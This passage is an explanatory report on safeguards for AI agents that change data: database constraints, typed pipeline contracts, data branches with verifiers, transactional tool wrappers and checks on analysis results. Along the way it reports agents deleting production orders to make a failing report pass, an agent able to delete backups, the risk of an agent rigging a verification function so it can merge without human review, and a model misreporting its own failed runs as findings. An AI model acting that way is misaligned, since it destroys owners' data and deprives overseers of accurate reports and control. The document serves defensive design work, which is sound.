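The prototype has a serious gap, though. It relies on every writer calling the checking functions, which Kalumin and Deshpande wrote by hand, and it doesn't intercept ordinary SQL that skips them, which is the kind agents tend to write. Until a database builds the method in, a company would have to withdraw direct write access and let agents change the data only through those functions.

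Kalumin and Deshpande also propose, but haven't built, a component that manages rules over time. A new rule would at first only raise alerts, then block writes once experience had shown it was right. This would suit rules that a model has inferred from old application code, since a mistaken rule that blocks writes could stop legitimate work.

### Bauplan's typed contracts

Some companies keep their tables as files in cloud storage, where separate SQL and Python programs read and write them. Such a system, called a lakehouse, may have no single point where software can stop every bad write. Bauplan, a company that runs a lakehouse for people and agents, checks tables as they pass from one step of a pipeline to the next.

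Each step declares the columns it receives and returns. Montana, Marc and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Usual Type(s)*, give the notation, and a contract for orders_clean might look like this:

```
class CleanOrders(TableSchema):
    order_number: Annotated[Int64, Required]
    amount: Annotated[Float64, Required,
                      Doc('Order value in dollars')]
```

It requires a whole number and a decimal number in every row, with neither missing. Bauplan's principle, as Sheng, Montana and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, put it, is never to fail at a later moment if an earlier one was possible. There are three such moments:

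1. **While someone writes the code.** An ordinary type checker on the author's computer finds obvious mismatches. This works only for steps in Python.
2. **Before the run starts.** Bauplan's planning software compares each step's contract with its neighbours' and with the stored tables. If the cleaning step no longer promises an amount but the averaging step needs one, the run doesn't start.
3. **During the run, before Bauplan stores a result.** The software compares the actual data with the contract. If the cleaning step promises an amount but its code leaves the column out, or some amounts are missing, Bauplan rejects the table.

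Checking at the second moment is the most useful for agents because it catches mismatches between steps before the steps use computing time or touch data. Tools such as dbt also compare a step's output with a declared structure, but Montana and colleagues say that dbt does this only for SQL steps and doesn't check the whole pipeline against the stored tables before it runs. The two Bauplan papers describe a design but don't measure how many errors the contracts prevent.

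Contracts can also record where a column comes from. Montana and colleagues describe a pipeline that processes *Titanic* passenger data, in which two tables have a ticket class column. One column contains only first and second class, while the other contains every class. An analysis that uses the wrong column will run and look correct but may leave passengers out. A contract can specify which table the column must come from if the contract's author has noticed the difference.

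### Tests on the contents

Bauplan's contracts can also list a column's allowed values. Before merging a run's isolated changes, the platform runs any other data-quality tests its users have written. Such tests often use thresholds. For example, the system in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) warns if a step removes at least 30% of the rows, increases their number by at least 500%, or raises the share of missing values by at least 20 percentage points.

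These limits would catch an empty orders_clean table but not the most important mistake, which is removing all the repeated orders. That mistake leaves 8% fewer rows than the original table, and the correct table has 4% fewer, so both are well within the 30% limit. A 5% limit would separate them, but only someone who already knew the right answer would choose it, and it might reject a correct table next month if more orders were entered twice.

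### A valid table with the wrong answer

The 920-row table also satisfies every constraint and contract suggested here for orders_clean. Its order numbers are unique, its amounts are positive, its columns have the right types and no values are missing. It still gives an average of $50.00 instead of $56.25 because it lacks 40 orders, and the rules only check that the orders in the table are valid. Such rules are therefore far from a complete specification.

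A query can also count valid rows more than once. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (Karayannidis, 2026) describes a query that combines a table of revenue by sales channel with a table of units sold by product. Suppose a customer spends $60 online and $40 in a shop on the same day, and buys one unit each of three products. Joining the tables on customer and date pairs each of the two channels with each of the three products, which makes six rows. Adding up those rows gives $300 of revenue and six units, although the customer spent $100 on three units.

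The result's structure doesn't reveal the error, because it has the expected columns and types, with one row per customer and date. A small test may also miss it, because a customer with one channel and one product gets the right totals. Karayannidis proposes using the design alone to work out what a row represents at each step, and rejecting joins that multiply rows in this way. His evaluation is still in progress, so it isn't yet clear how many of these errors the method catches in practice.

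An agent can even make a table valid by damaging it. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) told agents that a nightly revenue report kept failing and asked them to make it work again. The cause was five orders with negative totals. In 19 of 612 runs, the agents deleted orders from the production data. These were small open models, so stronger ones may do this less often. But a rule against negative totals would not have prevented the deletions, because removing the offending orders makes the table satisfy the rule. If the negative totals had been refunds, the repaired report would have overstated revenue.

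Other wrong writes can't be detected from the table's structure. When agents in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* changed the wrong customer's account, the account existed and could hold the new value, so an ordinary constraint would not have rejected the change. Such errors are not rare among failures. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which a data analysis agent scored zero and found that 405 had returned normal-looking but incorrect output. One of these outputs was a well-formed 25-row table with its rows matched incorrectly.

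The company's earlier check for missing order numbers does reject the 920 rows, but it came from the written goal and can't be inferred from the table's structure. A foreign key from the orders table to orders_clean could enforce the same rule permanently. But the database would then refuse each new sale until someone had added it to orders_clean, so the rule works better as a test than as a constraint.

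## Keeping changes separate until they are approved

A test for missing orders protects other people only if it runs before they can read the new table. A data branch makes this possible by giving an agent an isolated version of the data, where nobody else sees its changes until someone merges them into the shared version. Programmers have long used a system called Git to work on code this way.

### How a data branch works

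*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the branches in Bauplan's lakehouse, which also checks tables against contracts between pipeline steps. Bauplan builds and sells the platform, and the performance figures come from the company itself.

Each write to a table creates a snapshot that never changes. A commit records the snapshot of every table at one moment and which commit came before it. A branch is a name that points to a commit, and the shared version is the branch called main. Creating a branch adds another name for an existing commit and copies no data, so it usually takes less than a tenth of a second. When the agent writes, Bauplan stores the new data and moves only the agent's branch to a new commit, so people who read main see no difference.

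For the orders, the work would go as follows:

1. The agent creates a branch from main, which gives it the real 1,000 rows and not a test copy that may be out of date.
2. It builds orders_clean on the branch.
3. A verifier, which is a program that inspects a proposed change and returns accept or reject, examines the branch.
4. A person reviews the differences between the branch and main.
5. Someone with permission merges the branch, and orders_clean appears on main.
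6. Main's earlier commit remains available, so the company can query it or restore a table from it.

Restoring an earlier version of a table also removes changes other people have made since then. If the company restored yesterday's version of the orders table, it would lose today's orders. Restoring orders_clean is safer because only the agent's code writes to it. Earlier versions also help only if the agent can't delete them. The PocketOS agent was able to delete the backups.

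### Publishing several tables together

Many lakehouses store tables in Iceberg, an open format that updates each table atomically, so readers see either the old version or the new one. But a pipeline usually writes several tables. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, a pipeline computes a table called Parent, uses it to compute Child, and uses Child to compute Grandchild. One run updates all three, but the next fails after updating Parent. Main now has a new Parent with an old Child and Grandchild. Each table is valid, but no complete run produced this combination.

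Suppose the company's pipeline builds orders_clean and then a summary table with the average. Yesterday a faulty run published 920 orders and an average of $50.00. Today a corrected run publishes 960 orders but crashes before it updates the summary. A colleague who multiplies today's order count by yesterday's average gets $48,000. Yesterday's tables would have given $46,000, and a complete run today would have given $54,000.

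Bauplan prevents this by giving every run its own temporary branch, where the run writes all its tables and any tests take place. If nothing fails, Bauplan merges the branch, and all the new tables appear on main at once. If something fails, main doesn't change, and the temporary branch stays open so that people can find the fault. Sheng and colleagues call this a transactional run.

A transactional run ensures that the tables come from the same complete run, but not that they are correct. If the run finishes with 920 orders and an average of $50.00, and no test fails, Bauplan will publish both tables.

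### An acceptance test for an untrusted agent

In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, Tagliabue and Greco (2025) borrow an idea from the 1990s, proof-carrying code, to decide whether to merge an agent's work. Proof-carrying code lets a computer run a program without trusting whoever wrote it. The recipient states safety conditions in advance, and the writer supplies the program with a formal proof that it meets them. The recipient then only has to check the proof.

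In their version, the recipient is the data's owner and the stranger is the agent. The owner writes a verifier that takes a branch and returns true or false, and the platform merges the branch only if the result is true. The decision to merge doesn't depend on which model did the work or how the model explains it.

The agent doesn't supply a formal proof, which would cover every input its program could receive. The business check examines only the tables on one branch. It can establish that these 960 rows match the current orders, but the same code might fail next month on an order with two different amounts. Tagliabue and Greco acknowledge that their verifiers are less about formal properties than about the business context of the tables. The verifiers therefore guarantee only the conditions that the owner listed.

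They demonstrated the idea in October 2025 on a pipeline they had deliberately broken by recreating a mismatch between two Python packages. In a sample run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the logs, created branches for debugging, changed the declared package versions and ran the code again. Other models, such as GPT-5-mini, failed to repair the pipeline, but their failures did not affect the production data. The demonstration was not a benchmark, so it provides no success rates. The fault was also easy for a verifier to catch, because a crashed pipeline produces no table, whereas a pipeline that runs without errors but drops 40 orders is harder to catch.

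Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues (2026) describe a more demanding verifier in *Skill Issues*. They had a model generate 780 data tasks with matching checks, to improve the written instructions that Bauplan gives to agents. One task is to build a table of subway trips between each pair of stations. The verifier checks that the table exists on the agent's own branch and not on main, then recomputes the whole table from the source data and compares the two. A similar verifier for orders_clean would catch altered customer names, which the company's existing checks miss, provided that whoever wrote the verifier's query had understood the goal.

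### How a failed run can still reach main

To test whether transactional runs really hide unfinished work, Sheng and colleagues described commits, branches and runs in Alloy, the program that searches for sequences of actions that break a rule. It found this one:

1. A user's run updates Parent on a temporary branch and fails before it updates Child. The branch stays open.
2. An agent finds the open branch and creates its own branch from it.
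3. The agent does some other work there, and its run succeeds.
4. The agent's branch is merged into main, which now has the new Parent and the old Child.

The platform's rules allow every step, yet readers see the half-finished update that the temporary branch was meant to hide.

Bauplan could hide failed branches, as databases such as PostgreSQL hide the changes of a failed transaction. But then, if only the code for Child was wrong, a later run couldn't save time by starting from the finished Parent. Sheng and colleagues left the problem open in January 2026 and again in *GitLake* in July. One possible compromise is to let agents build on a failed branch but refuse a merge until they have rebuilt every table that depends on the changed ones.

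### Ten new orders

A run that finishes can also cause trouble if main changes while the agent's branch is open. Suppose a colleague adds ten orders of $420 each to the shared orders table.

| | When the agent created its branch | When it is ready to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the shared orders table | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Different orders | 960 | 970 |
| Total value, counting each order once | $54,000 | $58,200 |
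| Average order value | $56.25 | $60.00 |

The agent's orders_clean has 960 rows, and the verifier has accepted it. The verifier would accept the table again if it ran on the branch, because the branch still contains the old orders table. The agent added orders_clean and the colleague changed orders, so a merge that checks for tables changed on both sides finds no conflict. After the merge, however, orders_clean would be missing ten orders, so the condition "every order number in the orders table is in orders_clean" would fail on main even though it holds on the branch.

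*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with code. One agent finds no references to a definition and deletes it, while another sees the definition and adds a reference to it. They edit different files, so the changes merge cleanly, but the program now refers to something that doesn't exist. DoltHub, which makes a database called Dolt that supports branches, gives an example with a foreign key. One branch adds a row that refers to a customer, say, and another deletes that customer. Each branch is valid, but the merged data has a row that refers to a missing customer. Dolt refuses to commit such a merge until someone repairs the data.

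The verifier therefore has to examine the merged data. Bauplan's published procedure for a run tests the temporary branch and then merges it, which leaves a gap if main has changed. Bauplan's *conflict management* page covers the case where two users change the same table, and advises the second user to run the pipeline again on a fresh branch from the new main. The same advice suits the orders. On the fresh branch, the company needs to repeat these steps:

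- Rebuild orders_clean, because running only the checks would reveal the ten missing orders but not add them.
- Recalculate the average.
- Run the verifier on the new tables.
- Ask the owner again, because the earlier approval was for a different version.

The test on the three-row example needs repeating only if the agent's code has changed, because nothing else affects its result.

The old average isn't necessarily wrong, either. The written goal covers all orders in the table "when the agent starts", so $56.25 still answers the user's question if the agent reports the date and time with it. But readers of a shared table called orders_clean will assume it is current, so the company could either publish the 960 rows under a name that includes the cut-off time or run the pipeline again.

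### Which changes should stop a merge

Software can record the version of everything an agent reads and use that record to detect whether the agent's inputs have changed. At the merge, it confirms that none of those versions has changed and publishes the new data in the same atomic step. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that, if every change goes through this procedure, the result is the same as if the agents had taken turns. The record has to be complete, though. If an agent looked up an exchange rate on a website, its work also depends on that rate, which a database won't have recorded.

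A version check also stops merges when the other changes are harmless. If the colleague had only added an internal note to an order, the orders table would have a new version and the agent would have to start again. An alternative is to test the condition that matters, such as whether orders_clean contains every order with the right amount. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods in PostgreSQL. When a change did not affect whether an action was safe, the version check still blocked 80% of the actions, while the condition check blocked none. But the condition check missed all five types of hazard that its conditions did not cover. For example, a condition that covers only order numbers and amounts would let the agent publish a customer's old address after a colleague had corrected it.

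Their experiments also show that the software, not the model, should keep the record of versions. When the check relied on the version number that a model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote the wrong number. None did when the software used its own record. In cases where no retry was safe, agents tried again 48.2% of the time when the refusal gave only the fact that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data, compared with 1.6% when it included the failed condition and the current value. A message such as "ten orders are missing from orders_clean" is therefore more useful than "merge refused", although these were small open models and stronger ones may need less help.

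If new orders arrive every few minutes and a review takes an hour, the data will always have changed by the time the reviewer finishes. Bauplan recommends that only scheduled jobs write to main, using code that people have already reviewed. For the orders, finance would approve the code and the checks, and a job would then run both on the current data. Nobody would review the rows before they reached main, so the checks would have to be good enough to replace that review.

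In *GitLake*, Sheng and colleagues report only about ten conflicts per 100,000 attempted merges, but a merge can go wrong without a conflict. Bauplan's documentation describes a user who merges a table with the same name as a colleague's table but different data. The platform treats this as an ordinary update and silently replaces the colleague's table. If another team already had a table called orders_clean, the agent could overwrite it this way. To avoid this, Bauplan suggests separate namespaces, which work like folders for tables.

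### Databases that branch slowly or not at all

In *BranchBench* (2026), Ang and colleagues tested five database systems on workloads in which agents repeatedly create a branch, change the data and evaluate the result. None of the systems completed the benchmark, even with a modest amount of data. They found that systems that give each branch its own computing resources take longer to create branches, while those that run all branches together create them quickly but then process data more slowly.

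Newer designs may do better. *Git4Data* (2026) reports that its data-cleaning workload took at most 3.2 times as long when the data grew tenfold. It also reports a test with 1,000 agents running at once, each on its own branch, in which the main load came from the agents' queries rather than the branches. A company that wants one agent to clean one table needs far less capacity.

Some systems have no branches. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that agents often work with live systems, including production databases, that nobody can copy for each agent. Even where the data can branch, an agent may have tools that act outside the branch.

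### Cordon: holding back changes and messages

An agent might edit files, change a table and send a message, all for one task. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat the whole task as one transaction. (*Agentic Transaction* (2026) does something similar for data analysis.) Cordon sits between the agent and its tools and works in three phases:

- **Prepare.** Changes to files go into a shadow copy that only the agent sees. Messages and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce later ones.
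- **Validate.** Cordon checks the waiting changes, the outbox, the agent's permissions and the record of results together.
- **Commit or abort.** If everything passes, Cordon applies the changes and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a transaction *T* as

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

*C* stands for the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. *E* is the set of external effects, which must still be in the outbox. *W* and *D* are the writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to reverse.

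Checking the task as a whole can reveal a problem that no single call shows. In one example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message to the team. Reading logs and notifying colleagues are both normal, but the summary may reveal the key. Cordon records the link between the message and the logs, so it can stop the message even if the key no longer appears in its original form.

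#### The evaluation

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each contained a risk, such as a command that quietly changes a sensitive file. Without protection, agents carried out the harmful action in all 45. Imitations of existing defences, such as filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 beforehand, noticed five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon intercepted all 45 beforehand. The researchers designed these workflows around the kind of risk that Cordon checks for and used one model, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how Cordon handles other risks. An interception can lead to a request for approval, and protection then depends on the person who answers. When the researchers approved every request, there were 45 requests.

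In 15 trials, Cordon undid the file changes from a failed step in a median of four milliseconds, and the task could continue each time. Git's strongest clean-up commands allowed this in only 12 trials because they did not restore changed file permissions.

The average workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds if the approver accepted everything and 23.6 seconds if the approver refused risky actions, because refusals ended some runs early. On ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% with and 87.5% without on one benchmark, and 100% both ways on the other).

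The prototype's shadow copy covers files and some settings, so a shared table would need a data branch instead. Cordon's guarantees also don't cover tools whose effects it can't observe, so it blocks those tools or records that the agent used them.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Cordon can't take back a message after releasing it. The remaining option is compensation, a second action that makes up for the first, such as a refund for a mistaken payment. Database researchers proposed sagas in 1987 for long processes that may need compensation. A saga divides the process into small transactions, each with a prepared action that compensates for it.

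*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists the limits of this approach. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed. When several agents work at once, undoing one agent's action may require changes to what the others have done since. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adds that an earlier system relied on a model to find the compensating action, and the model could invent a wrong one. It is safer for a person to choose the action when setting up the tool.

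Repeating an action can do as much harm as failing to undo it. If the software crashes just after sending a payment, it may have no record of whether the payment went through. Cordon doesn't send such an action again unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Mraz and colleagues want outside services to treat requests as tentative until the agent's software confirms them, so that an unconfirmed payment would lapse. Few agent systems can currently undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep information over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

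Suppose the orders agent also has to email every team that the cleaned table is ready and that the average is $56.25. The agent should send the email after the merge, because someone can resend an email that fails, but an email sent before a failed merge would be false. The ten new orders also make the unsent email out of date, so the agent has to rewrite it along with the table. If the email has already gone out, the company can send a correction, but by then someone may have set the free-delivery threshold at $56.25.

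### Who reviews the changes, and who may approve them

Agents can create branches much faster than people can review them. *Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once* reports more than a million new Bauplan branches in one quarter and says several versions of the same table are now likely to exist at any moment. In *GitLake*, Sheng and colleagues expect that "verification will soon be the bottleneck". They have experimented with queries that run across several unmerged branches and return a less definite answer, so that not every analysis needs a merge. Such queries suit quick questions, but a table that other teams rely on still needs one approved version.

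In *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2026) run the verifier first and ask a person last. This saves the reviewer from looking at work that a program can reject. It can also make the reviewer careless, because everything that arrives has already passed a test. Since people tend to approve what they are shown, the review should concentrate on what the verifier can't judge. For orders_clean, the reviewer could see a summary: 960 orders included, 40 surplus rows left out, no changes to existing tables, and the time of the data used. Showing a few of the surplus rows would also help, since the reviewer may recognise them as double charges.

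An agent that can merge its own branch can do so without human review. The sample script in *GitLake* merges if the run has succeeded and `verification_passed` returns true, but an agent that writes such a script could also write that function to always return true. Tagliabue and Greco therefore suggest removing the agent's permission to merge into main, so that a person must review its changes first.

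The right approver depends on which tables the branch changes. The user who asked for the average can say whether orders_clean answers the question, but can't approve a change to the orders table, which the finance department owns. Finance may not know everyone who uses the table. If an agent had deleted the 40 surplus rows on its branch, the comparison with main would list them while the shared table still had them. Finance could then check with the table's other users, including the billing team, before anyone merged the deletion.

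## Checking the result of the analysis

An agent that only reads data can still give the user a wrong answer. Suppose the user asks only for the average order value, and the agent runs one permitted query on the orders table and reports $50.00, which is wrong. The postconditions for orders_clean don't apply because the agent built no table, and there is no merge to approve or change to undo.

Five checks can help. The later ones need more knowledge from outside the analysis.

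| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the result to its data and code | A missing filter, the wrong table, out-of-date data | A choice that also looks sensible to the reader |
| Recompute it by another route | Slips in the calculation, rows counted twice | A misreading that both calculations share |
| Vary the disputed choices | A conclusion that depends on one choice | A choice that nobody thought to vary |
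| Look for contrary evidence | Facts that don't fit the answer | An error that also affects the other evidence |
| Ask someone who knows the data | A wrong idea of what the rows mean | Details that the person doesn't see |

### Tracing the result to its data and code

Provenance is the record of which data, code, parameters and decisions produced a result. For the $50.00, it should include the version of the orders table and this query:

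```
SELECT AVG(amount) FROM orders
WHERE order_number IN
  (SELECT order_number FROM orders
   GROUP BY order_number HAVING COUNT(*) = 1);
```

The last line keeps only orders that have a single row. A colleague who reads SQL can see that the agent has dropped every repeated order instead of counting it once. Most users would need the same information in another form, such as "920 of 960 orders included".

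*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how unclear a figure can be without its provenance. In a simplified version of a real session, a product manager asks Google's Gemini where mobile shoppers from other countries run into trouble. Gemini picks out South Africa, where it says 31.30% of users leave between putting something in a cart and reaching the checkout. That could be a share of all visitors or only of those who put something in a cart. The code shows that 67.3% of South African mobile visitors put something in a cart and 36% reached the checkout, so the figure is a share of all visitors. Of those who put something in a cart, 46.5% left (31.3/67.3). A manager who took 31.30% to be that share would underestimate the problem by about a third.

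Their own system makes such figures easier to trace. The agent's tools save each step and its result in a table, and the agent links every figure in its answer to a cell in that table. A user who points at "31.30%" sees the two filters (mobile devices and South Africa), the stages from viewing a page to buying, and the subtraction.

Law and colleagues tested the display in two experiments, each with 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis. A third saw statements with these links, a third saw them with Python code, and a third saw them with no explanation. In the first experiment, all ten statements were correct. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), people rated them 2.55 on average with links, 2.44 with code and 0.93 with no explanation. Code raised the ratings almost as much as links did, although 17 of the 30 people who saw it were beginners at coding or had never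 done any. Some of them may have trusted the statements because they came with an explanation, rather than because they had followed it. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) warns that explanations can make AI results more credible without making them more correct.

In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong. Two misreported a computed value, for example by giving 1,844 times as "over 2,000 times". The other two lacked a filter, so a figure described as covering people aged 45–70 covered all ages. People who saw links rated the wrong statements as less accurate than the other two groups did. However, the display marked each error in red, so the result shows that people pay attention to a warning, but not that they would have found the errors by reading the steps.

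### Recomputing by another route

A second calculation should share as little as possible with the first. For the orders, one calculation takes a single amount for each order number, adds these amounts and divides the total by the number of orders, which gives $54,000/960 = $56.25. Another takes the total of all 1,000 rows, $62,000, and subtracts $8,000 for the 40 surplus rows, which also gives $54,000. If a faulty join had counted some rows twice in one calculation, the other would almost certainly give a different result.

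Suppose that two agents both take "remove the duplicates" to mean "leave out every order that appears twice". The first averages the orders that have a single row and gets $46,000/920 = $50.00. The second subtracts $16,000 for all 80 repeated rows from the $62,000 total, divides by the remaining 920 rows and also gets $50.00. Their code differs and neither made an arithmetic mistake, but if a third agent reported the right answer, $56.25, a majority vote would reject it.

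Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but voting couldn't identify which model was right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all got the same six of 46 science questions wrong. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. However, the sample was too small to show that the models shared more wrong answers than chance would produce.

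Choosing a second model from another company helps only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer about two percentage points more often if they had the same developer. More accurate models also gave the same answer more often when both were wrong, so better models may not remove the problem. All three studies used test questions with fixed answers. Models may share errors more or less often in data analysis, where there are more ways to be wrong.

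Disagreement is more useful. If one agent reports $50.00 and another $56.25, comparing their code will show where they parted.

### Varying the disputed choices

A sensitivity check repeats the analysis with a different choice each time to find out which choices affect the conclusion. Ambiguous requests can lead agents to quite different results, but not every difference matters for the decision. The company can compare the averages by checking which orders would qualify for its free-delivery offer under each one.

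| Choice | Average | Orders that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Count every order once | $56.25 | 40 of 960 |
| Count every row | $62.00 | 40 of 960 |
| Leave out every repeated order | $50.00 | 960 of 960 |
| Count every order once, including the ten $420 orders that arrived later | $60.00 | 50 of 970 |

Three of the four averages lead to the same policy. Any threshold above $50 and up to $200 selects the large orders and none of the small ones. The company can therefore put off choosing a cut-off date, but it has to decide whether repeated orders count, because leaving them out would give everybody free delivery.

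The check doesn't show the company which choice is right, and it covers only the choices someone has listed. If the user wanted the average per customer instead of per order, none of the four rows in the table would give it.

### Looking for contrary evidence

An analyst can also check whether other things that should be true if the answer is right are in fact true. If the agent dropped repeated orders because the records were unreliable, those orders should look similar to the ones it kept. But every order it dropped was worth $200, and every order it kept was worth $50. Because the exclusion removed all the large orders, calling them "duplicates" isn't enough to justify it.

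Agents can overlook such evidence in their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI had models carry out tasks from its staff's work. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models but limited them to so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Repeating a few of the failed runs with a higher limit would have exposed the mistake.

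Lee and colleagues want displays of an agent's findings to show the evidence for and against them, and the limitations of the data. But contrary evidence needs checking too. The payments the company received add up to $62,000, so comparing the orders with them would seem to support counting every row and would cast doubt on the correct total of $54,000.

### Asking someone who knows the data

The billing team can explain the discrepancy because it knows about the double charges, which no analysis of the orders table alone could have revealed.

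However, knowing the field isn't enough for people to find errors reliably. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find the flaws in eight AI analyses of a hypothetical TV maker's sales. Each analysis came with a plain-language explanation that the researchers had checked against the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus.

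The participants still missed flaws that could have led to bad decisions, and no flaw was obvious to everyone. When asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, the AI tried only $1,000. Half of the participants noticed. Most didn't object when an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, which marketing staff know about. They were better at spotting mistakes in what the AI had done than what it had left out. For example, nobody named a factor that the AI should have added to its sales forecast.

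In a second survey, 18 other professionals saw explanations divided into clear steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives the AI could have chosen. On one task, eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed that the AI had tried just one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. The alternatives were often technical, and some participants found them hard to assess. But on four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws.

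These groups were small, and Virk and Liu note that people might catch more errors in their own company's data. Some participants wanted graphs and concrete figures instead of statistical measures. Since omissions were hard to notice, a display should probably list them. The billing team can spot the problem in "average $50.00; 40 orders worth $8,000 left out", but not in "average $50.00 after removing duplicates". A specific question, such as "Are these 40 orders real sales?", is likely to get a more useful reply than "Does this look right?"

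### An agent that checks each step

Software can run some checks while the analysis is still under way, before an early mistake affects later steps. *Agentic Transaction* (August 2026) describes ACID-Agent, a data agent named after the four properties of database transactions: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. It divides a task into at most 20 cycles, each with three phases:

1. **Exploration.** The agent runs code that only reads the data, and a model summarises what it finds. This takes up to four rounds and ends early if new rounds add little.
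2. **Execution.** The agent writes and runs code for the next step of the analysis.
3. **Validation.** The agent looks for execution errors, has a model reflect on the step, and applies two confidence tests. If any of these reveals a problem, it tries again, at most twice.

#### How it measures confidence

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each possible next token a probability. For an output with tokens *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>n</sub> in a context *c*, ACID-Agent defines

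confidence = exp( (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*<sub>i</sub> | *c*, *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>i−1</sub>) ).

An output's confidence is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. For example, an output with two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, would have a confidence of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

The first test checks decisions such as filters by comparing confidence in the filter the code used with confidence in the alternatives that came up during exploration. If the gap is less than 0.25, the evidence doesn't clearly favour the chosen filter, and the agent tries again. The second test measures confidence in important parts of the code, once with the exploration notes in the context and once without them. If the two measurements differ by less than 0.50 even for the part the notes affect most, the code may not be based on what the agent found in the data.

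The large models that do the analysis run on a service that doesn't reveal token probabilities, so a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, computes the scores. The scores therefore don't measure the large models' confidence.

When an attempt fails, ACID-Agent removes the attempt's intermediate results from the agent's memory and leaves its changes out of the workspace. The next attempt receives only the feedback from validation. Changes from steps that pass go into the workspace, where the agent can add but not overwrite. The system also records tool calls, exchanges with the model and file versions.

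#### How much it helped

The evaluation used KramaBench, a set of 104 data science tasks in six fields, based on 1,700 real data files. It compared ACID-Agent with Claude Code running the same models.

| Model | Score with Claude Code | Score with ACID-Agent | Gain in points | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.0% | 74.6% | 10.6 | $0.08 → $0.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 | $0.12 → $0.61 |

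The "10.6% improvement" in the paper's summary is in percentage points. The relative improvement is 10.6/64.0, or about 16.6%. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the gain was much smaller and the cost was five times as high.

In three runs on the environmental tasks with Qwen, Claude Code averaged 63.9% and ACID-Agent 88.9%, but a task's score typically varied between runs by 30.9 points with Claude Code and 18.6 points with ACID-Agent. If tasks in the other fields vary as much, chance would typically shift the difference between two overall scores by about 3.5 points. The gain of 10.6 points is therefore probably real, but the gain of 3.2 points could be due to chance. With Qwen, ACID-Agent improved most on the environmental tasks, while its score on the archaeology tasks did not change.

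Other tests on the environmental tasks, again with Qwen, help explain the gain. ACID-Agent scored 90.0%, while a simpler agent without the transactional design scored 65.2%. When failed attempts stayed in ACID-Agent's memory and workspace, its score fell to 78.3%. Taking a majority vote over three runs of Claude Code raised its score from 70.2% to 75.2%, but required processing more than twice as much text as ACID-Agent. Voting can reduce random differences between runs, but it can't correct a mistake that most runs make.

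#### Confidence and the user's intent

The confidence tests check whether the data support a step, not whether the user wanted it. In the orders table, exploration would find 40 order numbers that occur twice. That is a reason to do something about repeated orders, but not a reason to choose one treatment over another. Suppose the small model's confidence is 0.7 for dropping every repeated order and 0.3 for keeping one copy. The gap of 0.4 would pass the first test, and the agent would then report $50.00.

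Two users could type the same request about the same table and want different averages. The model would receive the same text from both, so its scores would be the same too. Only further information from the user, such as a written goal or an answer to a question, would show which average each one wanted.

### Reviewing an agent's finished work

Asking an agent to review its own analysis has another weakness, because models tend to rate their own writing more highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* studied this bias in models from the time of GPT-4, which scored article summaries from one to five. Those models are now old, but until someone shows that newer ones don't have this bias, an agent's approval of its own analysis is weak evidence that the analysis is good.

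Even the strongest models still need someone to review their work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

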